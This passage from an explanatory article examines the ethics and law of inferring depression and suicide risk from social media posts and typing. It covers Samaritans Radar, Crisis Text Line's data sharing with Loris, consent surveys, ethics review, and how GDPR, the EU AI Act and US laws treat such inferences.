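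At least one randomised trial has tested a response to machine-generated flags. *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app. When a classifier flagged a post as a sign of crisis, the app referred the person to crisis services. Only about 22% said they were very likely to use those services. Many said they just wanted to chat, or that their thoughts were too intense.

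Some users, chosen at random, also went through a short automated exchange designed to address such obstacles. Several hours later, they were 23% more likely than the others to report having used a crisis service. So the wording and design of a message can affect whether people seek help, and a platform that only shows a phone number may be missing an easy improvement.

Only 41% of the trial's participants answered the follow-up questions, and those who had contacted a service may have been more willing to reply. Everyone in the trial had been flagged and received referrals, so it compared two responses to a flag and did not test whether flagging people was better than leaving them alone. Koko's users had chosen to join a support app, so they might accept an automated message about suicide more readily than someone who posted a bleak joke on Facebook.

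A school district could run a more direct test, which would be easier than a trial of police visits. It could start monitoring in some randomly chosen schools a year before the others and compare students' anonymous survey answers about suicide attempts and seeking help. The trial would almost certainly be too small to detect a change in deaths, but attempts and help-seeking are common enough among teenagers to measure.

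### When people stop writing about distress

Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar who studied Facebook's programme, warned in 2018 that people might fear a police visit and stop discussing suicide openly. Similar worries arose over Samaritans Radar, a British charity's Twitter app described in the next section. This harm is hard to measure because there is no record of the posts people decide not to write.

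Surveys offer some indirect evidence. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, about six in ten students at schools with monitoring agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online. The question was not specifically about distress, so students could agree because they were withholding other things, and people describe their own behaviour imperfectly. Still, a student who avoids writing anything that adults might misread will probably be careful when writing about suicide too.

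If people do write less, fewer of their friends will know that anything is wrong. Daniel Reidenberg, the director of a suicide prevention charity, says in a statement Meta publishes in support of its programme that when people can't share their pain, others lose a chance to intervene. Facebook's software also depended on people writing openly, because friends' worried comments were among its strongest clues. A programme that frightened people into silence could therefore produce fewer alerts while more people went without help, and a company that counted only its alerts might mistake the drop for good news.

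## Does posting in public amount to consent?

Anyone online can read a public tweet, so a researcher or a worried friend arguably shouldn't need permission to analyse one. The writer chose to publish it, and the platform's terms of service usually warn that third parties may obtain public posts. Software that flags a despairing message only makes a friend more likely to notice something they could already have seen. Asking everyone for permission is also impractical when a study covers 100,000 accounts, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

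The main reply is that the analysis produces information the writer never published. Ana, the invented user from earlier, told her followers that she was tired and had been awake all night. A model's estimate that she has a 27% probability of depression is a new claim about her health, and it may be wrong. She never chose to disclose it and may not know it herself. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018) notes that few users realise how much health information others can infer from their posts, and that insurers have a motive to infer it.

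This reply is weaker for someone who has tweeted "I was diagnosed with depression", because they disclosed the diagnosis themselves. But they probably had an audience in mind. Someone with 40 followers who tweets at 3 a.m. can reasonably expect very few people to see it, and an alert or a research dataset brings it to more people's attention.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a free Twitter app called Radar. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases such as "I hate myself", chosen with help from academics who studied the language of vulnerable people. If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, asked whether they were worried, and offered guidance on how to help. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) described this as giving friends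 a second chance to see tweets they might have missed.

Samaritans Radar scanned the tweets of people who had not signed up for it, and nobody told them it was doing so. A day after its launch, the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), a petition by the technology writer Adrian Short.

Many of the strongest objections came from people with mental illness. A stalker or bully could subscribe, like anyone else, and get an email whenever their target seemed most vulnerable. People with mental health problems had also built support networks on Twitter, where they often used the phrases that set off an alert. Some said they would censor themselves or leave. According to the petition, some people also now felt less able to phone the charity's helpline in a crisis.

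Samaritans replied that subscribers could already see the tweets. *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, Responsible Data's case study of the app, explains why this did not satisfy critics. Tweets move quickly down a timeline and followers miss most of them, so a public tweet can be close to private in practice, but Radar picked out the ones about distress and sent them to a subscriber's inbox.

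At first, the charity let only organisations ask it to ignore their tweets. After complaints, it let individuals opt out too. But people had to know about Radar to opt out, and the charity then had to keep a list of everyone who opted out.

Samaritans suspended the Radar app on 7 November, after nine days, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* reported that Samaritans had by then concluded Radar was "not the right online tool".

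The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had meanwhile examined whether Radar was legal. *ICO* (2015), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reproduces the regulator's letter to Samaritans. Samaritans had argued that it was not legally responsible for the data and that public tweets raised no privacy issue. The regulator rejected both arguments. It found that organisations must handle even public information fairly, and that people would not expect certain words in a tweet to trigger an email from Samaritans. It also found that such an email carried more weight than the tweet, even when the writer was not in distress. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law.

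Accuracy was part of the legal problem. The letter cites media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every correct one, and questions whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair. Most of Radar's pre-launch testers were connected with the project. But the regulator had received no complaints showing that anyone suffered damage during the nine days, so the evidence against Radar consists mainly of foreseeable risks and what users said they would do.

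Samaritans could have built the app to cover only people who had agreed to be monitored, as Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) pointed out. OpenAI uses roughly this design in letting ChatGPT users nominate a trusted contact.

### Crisis Text Line

Radar used public posts without asking the people who wrote them. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, had formal consent but used private conversations. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that it partly owned. Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris had advertised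 that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

Three days after Politico's report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

Every texter had received an automatic reply with a link to the terms of service, which permitted the sharing. Hardly anyone thought this was enough, and the technology researcher danah boyd, a board member who had voted to create Loris, didn't think so either. She wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that she had known nobody in crisis would read the terms. She had hoped Loris would teach more people the skills of crisis counsellors, but said that with hindsight she would have voted differently.

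But boyd defended using texters' messages, without their explicit consent, to train counsellors and to improve the algorithm that decides who gets help first when too many people text at once. She thought it would have been unethical not to use what the helpline had learned to help the next person in crisis. By this reasoning, what the messages are used for matters more than whether someone clicked "agree".

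EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, had supported the helpline's work on sharing anonymised data with academics, but argued that commercial use crossed an ethical line however carefully staff had removed identifying details from the messages. It noted that in 2016 the helpline had used the words "Never ever ever" on its website to rule out commercial use.

In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, the helpline's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), responded to later criticism by saying that the helpline had never made money from personally identifiable data and had gained nothing financially from Loris. This addresses the fear that someone could be identified, but not EPIC's objection to what the data was used for. Texters can now have their data deleted by texting DELETE, but they must still accept the privacy policy to use the service, and someone thinking about suicide is in a poor position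 to refuse.

### What do users say they would accept?

People are more willing to support the analysis of posts in general than the analysis of their own. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, asked British social media users about software that would look for depression in Facebook posts, so that charities could advertise their services to people who might need them:

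| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Support the idea | 60% |
| Would consent to analysis of their own posts | 44% |
| Would be comfortable with it without giving explicit consent | 15% |

Only 183 people completed the survey, many of them recruited through mental health charities, and 62% had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help. The respondents resemble the people such a system would try to reach, though they don't represent the general public. They were less comfortable with a human analysing their posts than with a computer doing so (2.25 compared with 2.68 on a five-point scale). This creates a difficulty for platforms, because human review is the usual safeguard against false alarms.

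Users' concern also depends on who does the research. For *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017) surveyed 564 British Twitter users. About 84% of those who answered had little or no concern about university researchers using their tweets, compared with 51% for government and 49% for companies. Yet 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing one of their tweets, and 90% expected anonymity if nobody asked. About three-quarters knew they had agreed to terms allowing Twitter to share their posts, so many people seem to know about the terms and still expect to be asked. The sample was not random, and the consent question was about quoting a tweet in print, not running a model on it.

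*Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media*, which focused on research into the side effects of medicines, also found divided opinion. Support depended mostly on whether the research clearly benefited society and protected users from harm. One participant would not have used social media at all if they had known researchers were reading their posts.

### Scraped posts, donated archives and research keyboards

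Consent works differently for the three main ways of collecting data:

| | Scraped posts | Donated archive | Research keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know about the study? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| When do they agree? | Never, beyond accepting the platform's terms | Usually after writing the posts | Before typing |
| How can they stop? | By deleting posts, though copies may remain | By asking the researchers | By removing the keyboard |
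| Whose data might come with it? | People they mention | Friends who commented or sent messages | Anyone who borrows the phone |

Asking permission sharply reduces the number of participants. In the Facebook study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, 26% of the emergency patients approached agreed to share their medical records and social media data, and about 10% shared Facebook posts. Some of the others may have had no account to share. People can agree to share a great deal when they know who is asking. De Choudhury (2025) reports in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* that more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders have given a research team their entire Facebook archives and their medical records since 2018. Owen (2024) suggests in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* that platforms could invite users to donate each post to research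 as they publish it.

Studies that use a research keyboard give people the clearest choice, since participants have to install the keyboard and can remove it. But the technology does not require that choice. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* notes that any computer a person uses could capture their typing patterns in real time. A website can record the timing of key presses in its own text boxes without the visitor installing anything.

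None of these methods gets consent from the people the model is later used on. A volunteer who agrees to help train a depression detector cannot consent for the strangers whose posts it will score. The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* lists this lack of consent as a danger of its own project. Some researchers withhold parts of their work for this reason. *A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder* (2019) declined to publish classification methods that health insurers could use to assess applicants. *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) withheld its mental health models and the list of features that influenced them most.

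### Why ethics boards often exempt public data

Ethics boards at American universities, known as institutional review boards, apply federal rules on research with human subjects. Under these rules, a study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people, intervenes in their lives, or uses private information that identifies them. A team that downloads public tweets does none of these, so a board may decide it has nothing to review. Even when a board considers such a study, the rules exempt secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available.

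The rules make sense if the danger lies in doing something to a person or exposing a secret, since reading a published letter does neither. Machine learning weakens this reasoning because the analysis itself may produce the sensitive information. Under the rules, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a depression detector without considering what an insurer might do with it.

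*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) lists this gap in oversight as the first of three areas of concern. The others are whether the data and models are valid, and what the research means for the people it affects. These problems compound one another. If no board examines a study, the researchers may never have to justify a doubtful label or explain who could misuse the result. In De Choudhury's summary, the paper calls for involving clinicians and the people whose health the models predict, agreeing on good methods and reporting them openly, and considering consequences that ethics boards don't normally cover.

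Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, examined 129 studies published between 2013 and 2022. Only 39% mentioned an ethics board, even to explain why one wasn't consulted, and 24% mentioned consent. About 8% mentioned any plan to share the results with the people or communities studied. By contrast, 96% explained whose data they included, which other researchers need to know to repeat the work. Some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, so these figures measure only what the papers disclosed.

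Recent studies still differ in how they handle ethics review. A university board ruled that *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), which analysed public posts, was exempt. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of how people disclose mental health problems on Twitter, had neither a board's approval nor a formal exemption. Its authors acknowledge that people who wrote the tweets may not expect anyone to analyse their experiences at scale.

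Full review of every study would take time that boards could spend on riskier research, and it would not guarantee consent, because boards can waive the consent requirement. Teachers College, part of Columbia University, proposes a middle course in which boards use a standard checklist to decide whether the data are truly public, whether disclosure could harm anyone, and whether a waiver is justified.

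### Inferred health data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about public posts. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing "data concerning health", which includes mental health, unless an exception applies. The UK has kept a very similar rule.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In 2022 it held that information can count as sensitive even if a protected characteristic can only be deduced from it, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A depression score attached to a named account is therefore very likely to be health data, even if the score is wrong.

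Four exceptions matter most here:

- **Explicit consent.** Accepting general terms of service is unlikely to be specific enough.
- **Data the person has "manifestly made public".** This may cover a tweet announcing a diagnosis, but it fits poorly with a diagnosis that software has inferred from other tweets.
- **Vital interests.** An organisation can act to save a life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting.
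- **Research.** EU or national law can permit it with safeguards, so the rules differ between countries.

A 2024 ruling shows the limits of the second exception. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered outside its platform, to target advertising at him. By the same reasoning, a woman who tweets about her depression has not given companies permission to look for symptoms in her other data.

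The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity, so a friend can still read Ana's tweets and worry about her. But an organisation needs a legal basis to scan them automatically for signs of depression or suicide risk. When Facebook announced in 2017 that it would extend its suicide detection beyond the United States, it left out the European Union, probably because of these rules.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

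Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the way a person types is biometric data, so a system that infers emotions from keystrokes falls under the ban. A system that infers emotions from the content of written text does not, because the words are not biometric data. An employer therefore may not use typing rhythm to detect sadness among its staff, but the ban would not stop it from scanning their emails for sad words. This distinction is strange, since text has so far revealed depression somewhat better than typing has.

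The distinction is open to challenge because the clause containing the ban does not mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, infer that limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

Under the guidelines, the medical exception is narrow. Software for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education, for example, remains banned, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by calling its keystroke monitor a wellbeing tool. The ban also covers job applicants.

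Outside workplaces and education, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### The gap in American health privacy law

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, protects information according to who holds it. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. HIPAA restricts who can see a psychiatrist's record that Ana has depression, but it normally does not apply when a social network or keyboard app company infers the same thing.

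The Federal Trade Commission fills part of this gap by acting against companies that deceive their users. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies after promising to keep it private. This approach works best when a company has broken a promise, and the regulator has weaker grounds to act against a company that openly reserves the right to infer its users' mood.

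Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, explicitly covers health information that a company derives from other data, including through algorithms or machine learning. Companies need consent to collect such data unless they need it to provide a service the person has asked for, and individuals can sue. The Act also treats keystroke patterns as biometric data if they identify a person. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals cannot sue under it.

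Washington's Act excludes people acting in an employment context and information that people have lawfully made available to the general public. A company could argue that public tweets therefore fall outside the Act, and the person who posted them could answer that the company's inference was never public. California's attorney general took the second view of that state's general privacy law in a 2022 opinion, concluding that an inference can be personal information even if a business drew it from public sources. Radar's critics had made much the same point in 2014.

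### When does the software count as a medical device?

Medical-device law could require evidence that a model works, which privacy law generally does not. Whether device law applies depends largely on what the maker says the software is for. In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition can be a device. The Food and Drug Administration does not regulate low-risk products that only promote general wellness. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is also exempt, provided they can check the basis for its advice themselves. The EU's definition of a device includes software for the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease.

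An app that claims to detect depression from a user's typing is therefore likely to count as a device in both places. If the maker sells the same model as a way to "understand your daily rhythms", it may escape regulation, although the calculations and errors are identical. A platform that describes its flags as signs of distress and shows a helpline number can also argue that it isn't diagnosing anyone. This gives a company with weak evidence a reason to make vaguer claims, and users may still interpret the result as a diagnosis.

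### Insurance, hiring and advertising

These laws leave different uses open:

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The GDPR requires an exception such as explicit consent. The AI Act classes life and health insurance pricing as high-risk but does not ban it. | Health insurers generally cannot charge more because of a person's health. Life and disability insurers can consider it. |
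| Hiring | The AI Act bans inferring emotions from typing. Analysing an applicant's text still needs a GDPR exception. | Disability law restricts medical examinations and bars discrimination, but no federal law bans scanning public posts. |
| Advertising | Online platforms may not target adverts by profiling people with sensitive data. | Federal law mainly punishes deception. Washington and some other states require consent for certain uses. |

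Life insurance is probably the most obvious use for these models in the United States, because insurers already ask applicants about their mental health. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that restricts unfair discrimination through outside data such as social media habits, but most states have no law that specific. There is demand for such data. When Crisis Text Line considered billing insurance companies, boyd writes, the companies really wanted its data. The board refused to sell any.

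The advertising rule in the European Union's Digital Services Act also applies to well-meant uses. It has no exception for consent or for charities, so a platform could not run the scheme that 60% of Ford and colleagues' respondents supported. A charity could still advertise its services to everyone, or beside the results of searches for help.

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to require a medical examination before making a job offer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a personality test designed partly to reveal mental illness counted as a medical examination. It is less clear whether software that reads an applicant's old tweets would count too, since the applicant doesn't have to do anything. Rejecting a qualified person because a model gives them a high score for depression could still be illegal discrimination, but an applicant who never learns of the score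 is unlikely to sue. In the EU, applicants have a right to ask an employer what data it holds about them, including any such score.
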